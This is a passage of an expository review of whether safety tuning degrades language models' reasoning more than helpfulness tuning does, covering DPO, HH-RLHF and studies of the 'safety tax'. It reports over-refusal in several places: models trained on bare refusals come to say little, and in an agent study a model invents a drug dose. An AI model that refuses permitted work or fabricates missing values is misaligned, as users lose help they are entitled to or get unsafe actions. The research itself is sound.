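# Safety Tuning, Helpfulness Tuning and the Loss of General Reasoning in Language Models

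## How preference tuning works and what the claim says

A large language model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text (tokens) and writes by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text, which gives it most of its knowledge and skill, and then tune it to behave like an assistant. Much of this later stage is preference tuning, which trains the model to favour the response that a person, or another model acting as judge, preferred out of two or more. Helpfulness tuning is preference tuning that rewards the more useful answer. Safety tuning is any training meant to make a model refuse or avoid harmful requests, whether it uses preferences or has the model imitate refusals.

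Either kind of tuning can lower a model's scores on tests of unrelated skills, such as school mathematics. A common claim is that safety tuning harms general reasoning and calibration (the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right) more than helpfulness tuning does. But the two kinds of tuning usually differ in much more than their aim, so identifying the cause of a drop in scores takes some care.

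### One prompt, two winners

Suppose a user asks how to open a locked filing cabinet without the key. One response explains how to do it with two paperclips, and the other declines to help with getting past locks and suggests a locksmith. Someone labeling the pair for helpfulness will pick the paperclip answer. Someone labeling it for harmlessness may well pick the locksmith answer, because they can't know whose cabinet it is. Although the responses are the same, training on the helpfulness label makes the paperclip answer more probable, and training on the harmlessness label makes it less probable.

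In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) defined "helpful" and "harmless" as most later work does. A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task, as long as the task isn't harmful. A harmless assistant politely refuses to aid a dangerous act, and avoids being offensive or discriminatory. They expected the two criteria to conflict whenever a user wants help with something harmful.

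### From imitation to preferences

The simplest way to tune a model is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to assign those responses higher probability, token by token. The data contains only examples to imitate, with no worse responses to compare them with.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also makes use of worse answers, by training on people's comparisons between responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, its language model at the time, into an assistant named InstructGPT. A team of about 40 contractors first wrote demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, on the rankings.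 The reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score. The score for one response minus the score for another represents the log odds that a person would prefer the first. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm (PPO) adjusted the assistant so that its responses scored higher.

Optimizing against a reward model without restraint tends to turn up text that the reward model overrates. The usual objective therefore includes a KL penalty, a cost on moving away from the starting point. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, training looks for the model that maximizes

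$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response and $r$ the reward. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability it assigns to $y$ given $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this step, normally the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses sampled from $\pi_\theta$. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence.

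This penalty can be very weak. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set its coefficient to 0.001 in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and suspected that they could have done without it. The penalty is also averaged over the tuning prompts, so if none of them involve algebra, it does not directly penalize changes in how the model does algebra.

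Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model and of the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

$Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ cheaply, since it sums over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels as soon as one subtracts the reward of one response from the reward of another to the same prompt. What is left is a reward-model loss written purely in terms of the language model's own probabilities:

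$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The chosen response is $y_w$ (for "winner"), the rejected one is $y_l$, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between zero and one. The average is over all pairs in the dataset.

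A small $\beta$ lets the model move further from the reference model before a pair's pull on it fades. At the start of training, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are identical, so both logarithms are zero and $\sigma$ is one half. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, $\sigma$ rises to 0.8 with $\beta=1$, and the pair loses most of its pull. With $\beta=0.1$, the default in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026), $\sigma$ rises only to 0.53, and the pair pulls nearly as hard as it did at the start. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the KL penalty is still present, but only implicitly, through the reference model in the denominators.

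The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it can fall even when the chosen response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected response's probability falls faster. The loss has no term for mathematics or science, so training affects those skills only because they depend on the same weights.

### The HH-RLHF dataset

HH-RLHF (for "helpful and harmless"), which Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic, has separate preference data for helpfulness and harmlessness, so it can be used to compare the two kinds of tuning directly. Crowdworkers chatted mostly with models of 52 billion parameters and saw two responses at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with any task that can be done in text and chose the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke harmful responses, for example by asking for help with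 a bank robbery or coaxing the model into toxic language, and chose the *more harmful* response. Training reverses this second choice and treats the less harmful response as preferred. The base collection holds about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness.

A response can easily win on a prompt of this sort by declining to answer. Bai and colleagues thought that just saying "I can't answer that" would probably earn a very good score. Many of the preferred responses in the harmless part decline to answer, and others are merely less bad than the alternative. Because the workers steered each conversation towards harm, the data rarely contain replies that thoughtfully explain what is wrong with a harmful request. Bai and colleagues regarded this as a flaw and advised others to have workers pick the better response instead.

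The helpful and harmless parts of the data conflict strongly. Reward models trained on only one part did much worse than chance at predicting the preferences in the other. The labels are also noisy, since Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. But the conflict between the parts matters less for the claim than the number of things that change together. The two parts have different prompts and different instructions to workers, their conversations move in opposite directions, and different kinds of response win. A researcher can therefore hold the starting model, the algorithm and the number of pairs fixed and still not isolate the effect of safety as a goal.

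### Measuring the loss

The alignment tax is a model's average benchmark score before tuning minus its average after. With $K$ tests and $c_k(\pi)$ for the score of model $\pi$ on test $k$,

$$\text{tax}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}c_k(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}c_k(\pi_\theta)$$

Kim and colleagues use this quantity under the name "catastrophic forgetting". A positive tax is a loss, and a negative tax is a gain. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the safety tax on reasoning in almost the same way, as the drop in average performance on reasoning prompts after safety tuning, but counts any gain as zero. This is fine for checking whether one model lost anything, but it is a poor choice for comparing two kinds of tuning, because it hides gains and makes the average tax over several models too high.

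An average also hides where the loss fell. Ten points off a test of instruction-following and nothing off four others gives a tax of two points, and so does a loss of two points on each of the five. Only the second pattern involves reasoning, so a claim about reasoning needs the separate scores. These are the tests that come up most:

| Test | What it asks for | Does it test reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
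| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects | Mostly knowledge |
| ARC-Challenge | Multiple-choice questions from grade-school science, the harder ones | Yes, at an easy level |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems that take several steps | Yes |
| MATH500 | 500 competition-style mathematics problems | Yes |
| GPQA | Multiple-choice science questions at PhD level | Yes, along with expert knowledge |
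| AIME | Problems from a US mathematics contest for strong high-school students | Yes |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 23 mixed tasks, many of them logic or tracking puzzles, on which earlier models trailed people | Yes |
| HumanEval | Short Python functions, which the tester runs to see if they work | Partly; studies usually count it as coding |
| IFEval | Instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit | No |

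Some of these tests are small. A year's AIME has 30 problems, so a single answer moves the score by 3.3 points, and HumanEval has 164, or 0.6 points each. They are also scored differently. On multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, researchers often check only which option the model gives the highest probability, while on GSM8K or AIME the model has to write out a solution. A model that starts declining questions or answering in one line could therefore score lower on the written tests and almost the same on MMLU, without losing any underlying ability.

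### From "alignment tax" to "safety tax"

Before there was evidence for it, Askell and colleagues described a general concern that alignment might impose a "tax", leaving aligned models weaker than raw ones. They tested this with a very mild intervention that didn't involve preference tuning. They either placed 14 sample conversations with a polite, helpful assistant before the test question or trained the model to act as if those conversations were there. Small models got worse at writing Python, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters got better. Models of every size did slightly worse on a word-prediction test.

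Ouyang and colleagues then found an alignment tax under RLHF itself. InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on two reading-comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), a test of common-sense sentence completion (HellaSwag) and translation from French to English. When a user's request was potentially harmful, Ouyang and colleagues had their labelers put helpfulness to the user first, and they left training the model to refuse for later work. So one of the founding examples of the alignment tax came from training that was mostly about helpfulness. Bai and colleagues, who trained on helpful and harmless preferences together, again found that small models got worse while large ones held steady or improved, and concluded that large models have essentially no alignment tax.

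The narrower term, "safety tax", arrived with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) coined it in *Safety Tax* after fine-tuning such models on refusals and finding that their reasoning scores fell. The term spread quickly enough that *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which covers work up to June 2025, gave it a section of its own. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) presents it as derived directly from the tax described by Askell and colleagues.

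The result from Huang and colleagues does descend from the 2022 work, but the experiments differ in several ways. Huang and colleagues used SFT rather than preference tuning, and they ran harder tests on a different type of model. They also tuned only for safety, so their experiment can't show whether helpfulness tuning would have caused a similar loss. A reader who compares their result with the milder findings of 2022 may conclude that safety tuning harms reasoning more than helpfulness tuning does, but the method, the models and the tests could also explain the difference.

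The claim has two parts. The first is that safety tuning reduces a model's general reasoning ability, which can be tested by measuring the same model before and after tuning, as long as the tests involve reasoning. The second is that safety tuning reduces it *more than helpfulness tuning does*. Testing this requires two copies of one model, one tuned for safety and the other for helpfulness, with the same algorithm, the same $\beta$ and about the same amount of data, because before-and-after measurements of safety tuning alone provide no comparison.

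The loss of reasoning may come from the goal of safety itself or from the form that safety data usually take. These data are usually stock refusals, often in another model's words, that were preferred because the alternative was worse. To separate the two causes, a researcher has to keep the goal and change the data, for instance by training a model to refuse the same requests in its own words and with its own reasoning. If most of the loss then disappears, it came mainly from the form of the data rather than from the goal.

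## The same model tuned for helpfulness or for harmlessness

The closest published test of the claim comes from a study with a different aim. Kim and colleagues wanted to pick out preference pairs that do less damage. As a baseline, they tuned each model on all the pairs in the helpful part of HH-RLHF's base collection and, separately, on all the pairs in the harmless part. The two resulting copies of each model had the same starting point and training recipe but different data.

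The starting models were Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One copy of each was trained on 43,835 helpfulness pairs and another on 42,537 harmlessness pairs. All four copies were trained using DPO with $\beta=0.1$ for three passes over the data, with all weights trainable. The developers had already tuned both starting models, including some safety training, so the experiment measures the loss from a further round of tuning.

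The average over five tests gives the claim almost no support. Llama lost 5.35 points under helpfulness and 5.42 under harmlessness. Qwen lost 2.31 and 1.49, so for Qwen helpfulness was the more expensive of the two. The separate tests changed as follows, in points:

| Test | Llama, helpfulness | Llama, harmlessness | Qwen, helpfulness | Qwen, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −2.56 | −3.12 | −0.47 | −0.49 |
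| ARC-Challenge | −2.05 | −3.76 | 0.00 | −0.77 |
| GSM8K | −8.64 | −8.34 | −0.23 | −3.34 |
| HumanEval | −3.66 | −5.48 | −4.88 | 0.00 |
| IFEval | −9.87 | −6.43 | −5.99 | −2.84 |
| Average | −5.35 | −5.42 | −2.31 | −1.49 |

### Which tests fell

Instruction following (IFEval) fell further under helpfulness tuning in both models, by a little over three points. *SparsePO* (2024), which tested variants of DPO on the same Anthropic data, also found its sharpest drop on IFEval. But the model in that study scored below 5 on every reasoning test before preference tuning, so those scores could not fall much.

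Of the tests here, ARC-Challenge and GSM8K measure reasoning most directly. Llama's average score on the two fell by about 5.3 points under helpfulness tuning and 6.1 under harmlessness tuning, while Qwen's fell by 0.1 and 2.1. As the claim predicts, the loss was larger under harmlessness tuning, by 0.7 points for Llama and 1.9 for Qwen. Helpfulness tuning harmed instruction following more, which offset this difference in the overall average.

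The extra loss comes from a different test in each model. Llama's two copies did about equally badly on GSM8K, where the harmlessness copy solved four more of the 1,319 problems, so Llama's whole gap comes from grade-school science questions. Qwen's gap comes mostly from GSM8K, where the harmlessness copy solved 41 fewer problems than the helpfulness copy. This doesn't look like a general weakening of reasoning, which ought to show up on both tests in both models.

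HumanEval, which tests writing short Python programs, could reasonably be counted as a reasoning test. Including it makes Llama's reasoning losses 4.8 points for helpfulness and 5.9 for harmlessness, but Qwen's become 1.7 and 1.4, which reverses the order. Qwen's better overall average under harmlessness also depends on HumanEval, where its two tuned copies differ by eight functions out of 164. Without that test, Qwen's average losses overall are 1.7 points for helpfulness and 1.9 for harmlessness.

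### How much could be chance

With gaps this small, it matters how far a score can move by luck. If a model has a true accuracy of $p$ on some kind of question and a test contains $n$ such questions, the standard error of its score is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error of a score is 1.1 points on GSM8K, 1.2 on ARC-Challenge (1,172 questions) and 3.1 on HumanEval. The gap between two copies has a standard error about 1.4 times as large, because both scores contribute to it. Qwen's gap of 3.1 points on GSM8K is then about two standard errors, and Llama's gap of 1.7 points on ARC-Challenge is about one. Averaged over these two tests, the copy tuned for harmlessness scores lower than the copy tuned for helpfulness by 0.7 points for Llama, with a standard error of 1.2, and by 1.9 points for Qwen, with a standard error of 1.0. Llama's difference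 could easily be due to chance, while Qwen's is suggestive of a real effect.

These estimates are probably a bit too wide in one respect, because both copies answered the same questions and will tend to miss the same hard ones. They are too narrow in another, because they ignore random variation between training runs. Kim and colleagues had each model write its single most probable answer, so retesting a copy would give the same score, but retraining it on the same pairs in a different order would produce a different copy. They report only one full-data run for each combination of model and goal.

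Kim and colleagues also tuned both models on eleven 5% subsets of each part, which provides a partial check on this. They drew one subset at random and picked the others by various methods, including their own. With the full-data runs, there are twelve comparisons for each model. On Qwen, the harmlessness copy scored lower on GSM8K in all twelve, by 3.3 points on average. On Llama, it scored lower in seven, higher in three and the same in two, and the average gap was zero. Llama's gap on ARC-Challenge also disappears over the twelve comparisons.

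The twelve comparisons aren't independent, since they draw on the same two pools of pairs, and most of the selection methods choose unusual pairs on purpose. Random selection gives the cleanest comparison. With only about 2,200 pairs on each side, Qwen lost 0.2 points on the two reasoning tests when tuned for helpfulness and 1.1 when tuned for harmlessness, while Llama lost 1.1 and 1.3. The full-data pattern therefore also appears in these smaller sets, with a visible gap for Qwen and hardly any for Llama.

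Harmlessness tuning on HH-RLHF seems to hurt Qwen's school mathematics more than helpfulness tuning does. The evidence doesn't support the same conclusion for Llama. The other selections also suggest that helpfulness tuning has a downside, since the helpfulness copy did worse at Python in 20 of the 24 comparisons across both models.

Even for Qwen, the scores don't show what went wrong. Its score on MMLU, where it didn't have to write anything out, fell by only half a point under either kind of tuning. The model may still know as much as before but write shorter or more hesitant solutions, or it may have become worse at working through several steps, which MMLU mostly doesn't test.

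### Points lost for each point gained

The comparison so far has held the amount of training fixed, but the two kinds of tuning were not equally effective at their own goals. Kim and colleagues measured this with preference accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Helpfulness tuning raised preference accuracy from 61.6% to 65.4% for Llama and from 62.8% to 66.2% for Qwen. Harmlessness tuning raised it from 45.3% to 53.9% for Llama and from 44.1% to 52.2% for Qwen, more than twice the gain for each model.

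Dividing the loss on the five tests by this gain gives a rough measure of how much general capability each model lost per point of preference accuracy gained. Llama lost 1.4 points under helpfulness tuning and 0.6 under harmlessness tuning, while Qwen lost 0.7 and 0.2. Harmlessness tuning therefore caused much less loss per point gained in both models. On the two reasoning tests alone, Llama still lost less under harmlessness tuning than under helpfulness tuning (0.7 points against 1.4), but Qwen lost more (about 0.25 points against almost none).

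There is some reason to expect a larger gain to bring a larger loss in reasoning, whatever the tuning goal. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) compared 13 DPO settings on Llama-2-7B and found that the further training had pushed the chosen and rejected responses apart, the lower the model scored on a set of logic probes (correlation −0.91). If that holds more widely, part of Qwen's extra loss under harmlessness may come simply from moving further towards the target. The same paper found that Mistral-7B's GSM8K score peaked at a setting where the model did poorly on the logic probes, so GSM8K may not be a good measure of general reasoning.

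The loss in reasoning per point gained is an imperfect way to compare the two kinds of tuning. Before tuning, both models favoured the rejected response on more than half of the harmlessness pairs, and a gain from 45% may be easier to get than a gain from 62%. A point of harmlessness also may not be worth the same as a point of helpfulness. After three passes over more than 42,000 pairs, the harmlessness copies were still only slightly better than chance on new pairs, so the training may not have taught them much about safety.

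The preference labels may explain part of this result. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge 49,388 pairs from HH-RLHF, and it rated 87.2% of the *rejected* responses as safe. Only 8% of the pairs had a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. If the harmlessness pairs used by Kim and colleagues are similar, most of them rank one acceptable reply above another, perhaps for its tone or caution. "Safety tuning" would then be a loose description of how the harmlessness copies were trained, and their losses would be weak evidence about training that clearly separates safe responses from unsafe ones.

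### Bare refusals and fuller answers

An older experiment varied the data as well as the goal. In *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques*, Thakkar and colleagues (2024) tuned four seven-billion-parameter models for helpfulness or harmlessness. Two of them, LLaMA-1 and Mistral-7b, had only learned to continue text. The other two, Vicuna-v1.3 and Mistral-7b-Instruct, were versions of these that had already been instruction-tuned to work as assistants.

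Thakkar and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, and QLoRA, a version that needs less memory. Both take less computation than training every weight and usually change the model less. The training was also much shorter. Each run used about 11,000 pairs (700 steps of 16), while the copies that Kim and colleagues trained on their full data used around 130,000, including repeats. However, Thakkar and colleagues ran every experiment with five random seeds, which makes their small differences a little easier to trust.

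They used HH-RLHF, with its many bare refusals, and BeaverTails, which has two answers to each question and a safety label on each answer, and whose safe answers tend to say more. These are the scores on BIG-Bench Hard after DPO with QLoRA:

| Starting model | HH-RLHF, helpful | HH-RLHF, harmless | BeaverTails, helpful | BeaverTails, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b-Instruct | 38.0 | 37.8 | 38.2 | 39.2 |
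| Vicuna-v1.3 | 33.5 | 33.1 | 35.5 | 35.8 |
| Mistral-7b | 39.7 | 14.9 | 41.8 | 40.2 |
| LLaMA-1 | 28.0 | 22.3 | 31.1 | 30.4 |

For models that were already assistants, the choice between helpfulness and harmlessness made hardly any difference. Mistral-7b-Instruct scored 38.5 before tuning, and every tuned version scored within a point of that. The case most like Kim and colleagues' experiment is this instruction-tuned model trained with DPO on HH-RLHF, where the helpful and harmless versions differ by 0.2 points. With BeaverTails, both assistants did slightly better after harmlessness tuning.

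Thakkar and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning and repeated the BeaverTails runs with ordinary LoRA, which brings the total to 24 comparisons on BIG-Bench Hard. The harmlessness version scored lower in 19 of them. Apart from two large failures, no gap in either direction exceeded 1.7 points, and the average gap was about 0.4. The MMLU results are similar, with a few wider gaps. Tuning for harmlessness may therefore produce slightly lower scores in general than tuning for helpfulness, but few users would notice the difference.

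Harmlessness tuning on HH-RLHF lowered Mistral-7b's score on BIG-Bench Hard from 39.5 to 14.9 and its MMLU score from 59.0 to 48.4. LLaMA-1 also ended well below its helpfulness-tuned version. But Mistral-7b scored 40.2 on BIG-Bench Hard after harmlessness tuning on BeaverTails, with the same algorithm and number of steps. The goal of harmlessness alone therefore can't account for the 25-point drop.

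Thakkar and colleagues attribute the difference to how informative the answers are. A model trained on bare refusals learns to say very little, while one trained on fuller safe answers keeps practising how to respond. That is plausible, but the datasets differ in other ways too. HH-RLHF has long conversations, while BeaverTails has single questions. For the harmless BeaverTails pairs, the researchers chose a response labelled safe over one labelled unsafe, whereas an HH-RLHF label shows only which response is less harmful. The BeaverTails version therefore had a clearer signal as well as fuller answers, and the experiment doesn't show which of the two protected the model.

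Mistral-7b also did worse on one test after tuning on BeaverTails. The test has the model continue toxic prompts, and a classifier gives higher scores to less toxic text. The model's score fell from 1.3 before tuning to −3.7 with harmlessness tuning and −9.4 with helpfulness tuning. Thakkar and colleagues describe this as degeneration and suspect that DPO works badly on a model without instruction tuning. Nearly all deployed assistants get instruction tuning first, so the collapse on HH-RLHF is better evidence of what bad data can do than of what safety tuning usually does.

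### How far datasets differ under one goal

If the data matter this much for harmlessness, they may matter as much for helpfulness. A comparison of one dataset of each kind would then be weak evidence about the effects of the goals themselves. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) provide a way to check this in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They used DPO to tune separate copies of one model, the 13-billion-parameter TÜLU 2, on 14 preference datasets. Their reasoning score, the average of GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, was 47.8 before tuning.

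HH-RLHF gave the lowest reasoning score of the 14 datasets, at 46.0, but Ivison and colleagues trained on its helpful and harmless parts together, so the result isn't evidence for or against the claim. The highest score, 50.9, came from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rates answers on several separate qualities. Capybara, a small dataset that also rewards better answers to ordinary requests, gave 46.4. Capybara's score was below the starting model's, while UltraFeedback's was well above it. The 4.5-point gap between them is larger than the extra loss from harmlessness tuning that Kim and colleagues found, which was 0.7 points for Llama and 1.9 for Qwen.

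These datasets range from about 7,000 pairs to 500,000, so the 4.5 points don't come from content alone. Ivison and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison within UltraFeedback. They made three sets of 10,000 prompts, with responses from strong, middling or weak models, and kept the source of the ratings the same. The reasoning scores were 46.5, 48.5 and 47.3, respectively. Oddly, the strongest models' responses gave the lowest score. Changing only the models that wrote the responses moved the reasoning score by up to two points, as much as changing from helpfulness to harmlessness did for Qwen.

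The 14 datasets don't show a consistent trade-off between safety and reasoning either. Two sets of votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, raised the reasoning score to just over 50 but cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with one set and 58.1 with the other. UltraFeedback raised reasoning slightly more and left safety almost unchanged at 91.9.

The training recipe also changes the result. When Ivison and colleagues cut HH-RLHF from 158,530 pairs to 60,908, the reasoning loss shrank from 1.8 points to 0.2. When they used the smaller set to train a reward model and then tuned with PPO, reasoning rose by 0.8 points. PPO beat DPO on reasoning by an average of 1.3 points across the five datasets on which they compared the two. The PPO models were also far more likely to write out their steps on mathematics problems, which again suggests that some of these gains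 and losses reflect changes in how a model answers.

The learning rate controls how much training changes the model at each update. Ivison and colleagues tried several values, including the one Kim and colleagues later used, and settled on a rate ten times lower. They also used different models and a smaller $\beta$, which has the opposite effect to a lower learning rate, so the two experiments aren't exactly comparable. Still, losses of eight points on GSM8K under both kinds of tuning look more like the result of aggressive training settings than a normal effect of preference tuning. Gentler settings might shrink both the losses and the gap between the two goals, but the published scores aren't enough to tell.

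### Agents that stop to ask

HH-RLHF uses different conversations to compare responses for helpfulness and for harmlessness. A better design would draw both kinds of preference pair from the same prompts and responses. Plaut (2026) comes close to this in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, which studies agents, models that use software tools to carry out a task in several steps. The 144 tasks come from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which another language model simulates the tools. Most of the tasks are legitimate requests that could go wrong, such as freeing up space on a full disk without deleting anything important.

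Plaut first ran 27 models on every task, which produced 3,888 transcripts. A judge model scored each transcript from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness. Two transcripts of the same task formed a safety pair if their safety scores differed by at least two points, and a helpfulness pair if their helpfulness scores did. Both kinds of pair came from the same pool of tasks and transcripts, in similar numbers (11,073 and 10,151 with one judge, 13,380 and 12,889 with the other). Plaut tuned four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with DPO and LoRA, repeated everything with three seeds, and tested the results on new tasks. To keep models from merely pleasing one judge, Plaut used the judge that had not supplied the training scores to score these tests.

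The results initially appear to support the claim strongly. With $\beta=0.1$, averaged over the models and judges, safety tuning lowered the helpfulness score from 2.22 to 1.69, while helpfulness tuning left it at 2.21. Safety tuning also raised the safety score from 1.35 to 2.18, as intended.

The helpfulness score, though, measures how likely it is that the agent completed the task, not how well it reasons. Plaut removed every mention of safety from the judge's instructions. An agent that refuses gets 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness. One that spots missing information and offers the user clear options typically gets 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness. One that goes straight ahead unsafely gets 0 or 1 for safety and full marks for helpfulness.

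One of the tasks is to give a patient "a larger dosage" of the diabetes drug metformin, without saying how much larger. Before tuning, Qwen2.5-7B found the current prescription of 1,000 mg, made up a new figure of 1,500 mg and entered it in the record. The judge gave it 3 for helpfulness. After safety tuning, the same model detected that the request contained no dose and prompted the user for one, and the judge gave it 2. Most people would say the safety-tuned model reasoned better. A fall in this score can therefore mean the agent has become less capable, more cautious or more sensible. To find out which, someone would have to test Plaut's tuned models on ordinary mathematics or science problems.

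Developers usually train for both goals, so Plaut also tuned models for one and then the other. The effect of safety tuning was much more durable. After a round of helpfulness tuning, 84% of its effect on the safety score remained, whereas safety tuning removed nearly all of the effect of earlier helpfulness tuning. Training on the average of the two scores didn't produce agents that were good at both, although the pool contained transcripts from models that were, such as GPT-5.1. Plaut mentions that the helpfulness tuning may simply have been ineffective, which is a serious possibility because it didn't raise the helpfulness score at all. If so, the asymmetry may be due more to this particular helpfulness data than to any lasting effect of safety training.

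### A tighter comparison

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) describes a dataset that would allow a fairer test. Each pair of answers has two labels, one for the more helpful answer and one for the more harmless. A researcher could tune one copy of a model on each set of labels and give both copies the same reasoning tests. The training texts would be identical, and only the labels would differ. So far the dataset has mostly been used for other purposes. *PKU-SafeRLHF* reports how often the tuned models beat others on helpfulness and harmlessness, and *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), which uses the same kind of data, also scores its models on those two measures.

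The harmlessness labels would need some cleaning first, because they mark the safer of two answers, which may still be unsafe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* used GPT-4o mini to check the chosen answers, and it rated 82.2% of them as unsafe. Training on those pairs could teach a model to comply with harmful requests in a slightly milder way. Only 6,962 of the 43,452 pairs set a safe answer against an unsafe one, but that is still about three times as many pairs as Kim and colleagues had in the random selection that lowered Qwen's reasoning score by a point. The pairs where the helpfulness and harmlessness labels favor different answers would matter most, since a pair with the same winner on both labels trains the two copies in the same way.

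## Reasoning models before and after safety training

The best-known evidence that safety tuning harms reasoning comes from reasoning models, where reported losses are several times larger than those Kim and colleagues measured. Huang and colleagues started with s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen-32B-Instruct on worked solutions to hard problems. The fine-tuning raised its scores but undid much of Qwen's earlier safety training. On 1,000 harmful questions from BeaverTails, Qwen gave harmful answers to 16.7% and s1.1-32B to 60.4%.

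To restore safety, Huang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. They trained all the weights for five passes over the data. They did this twice, with different data, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes on eight H200 chips:

- In DirectRefusal, which they built themselves, the thinking section is the same in every example: "I should not answer this question!" A refusal follows.
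- In SafeChain, which another team had published a month earlier, the thinking is long and depends on the request. In one example, the model considers why someone might want classified FBI information and what harm could follow, and then refuses.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7% |
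| s1.1-32B | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model very safe but lowered its average accuracy by 30.9 points. Reasoning training had added only 22.6 points, so the model ended up below ordinary Qwen on all three tests. Chance can't explain a drop that large. The SafeChain loss of 7.1 points is less certain. Although all three scores fell, the AIME drop amounts to three problems, and the drops on MATH500 and GPQA are about 2.2 and 1.4 standard errors.

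Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two more 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, using only GPQA to test reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B fell from 55.56 to 40.40 with DirectRefusal but only to 54.55 with SafeChain, a loss of two questions out of 198. LIMO-32B fell from 49.49 to 34.85 with DirectRefusal and to 41.41 with SafeChain.

After safety training with SafeChain, LIMO lost eight points of accuracy, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. A trade-off between safety and reasoning doesn't explain this loss, because the model didn't become safer.

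Huang and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek's model lost relatively little reasoning ability in safety training because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain responses, so the text already resembled its own output. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* later applied the same idea by rewriting safety data in the model's own words.

### The disagreement over SafeChain

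*SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reported that training on its data preserved reasoning and sometimes improved it. Huang and colleagues later wrote that their results contradicted this.

To build the dataset, Jiang and colleagues took 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful and harmless requests, half of them written to look like attempts to get around safety training. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B wrote five responses to each prompt. The researchers kept a prompt only if Llama-Guard, a safety classifier, classified all five responses as safe, and then picked one of the five at random. This left 40,000 examples, which they used to fine-tune two smaller models from the same DeepSeek family.

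| Test | Qwen-7B before | Qwen-7B after | Llama-8B before | Llama-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.0 | 79.5 | 74.1 | 74.1 |
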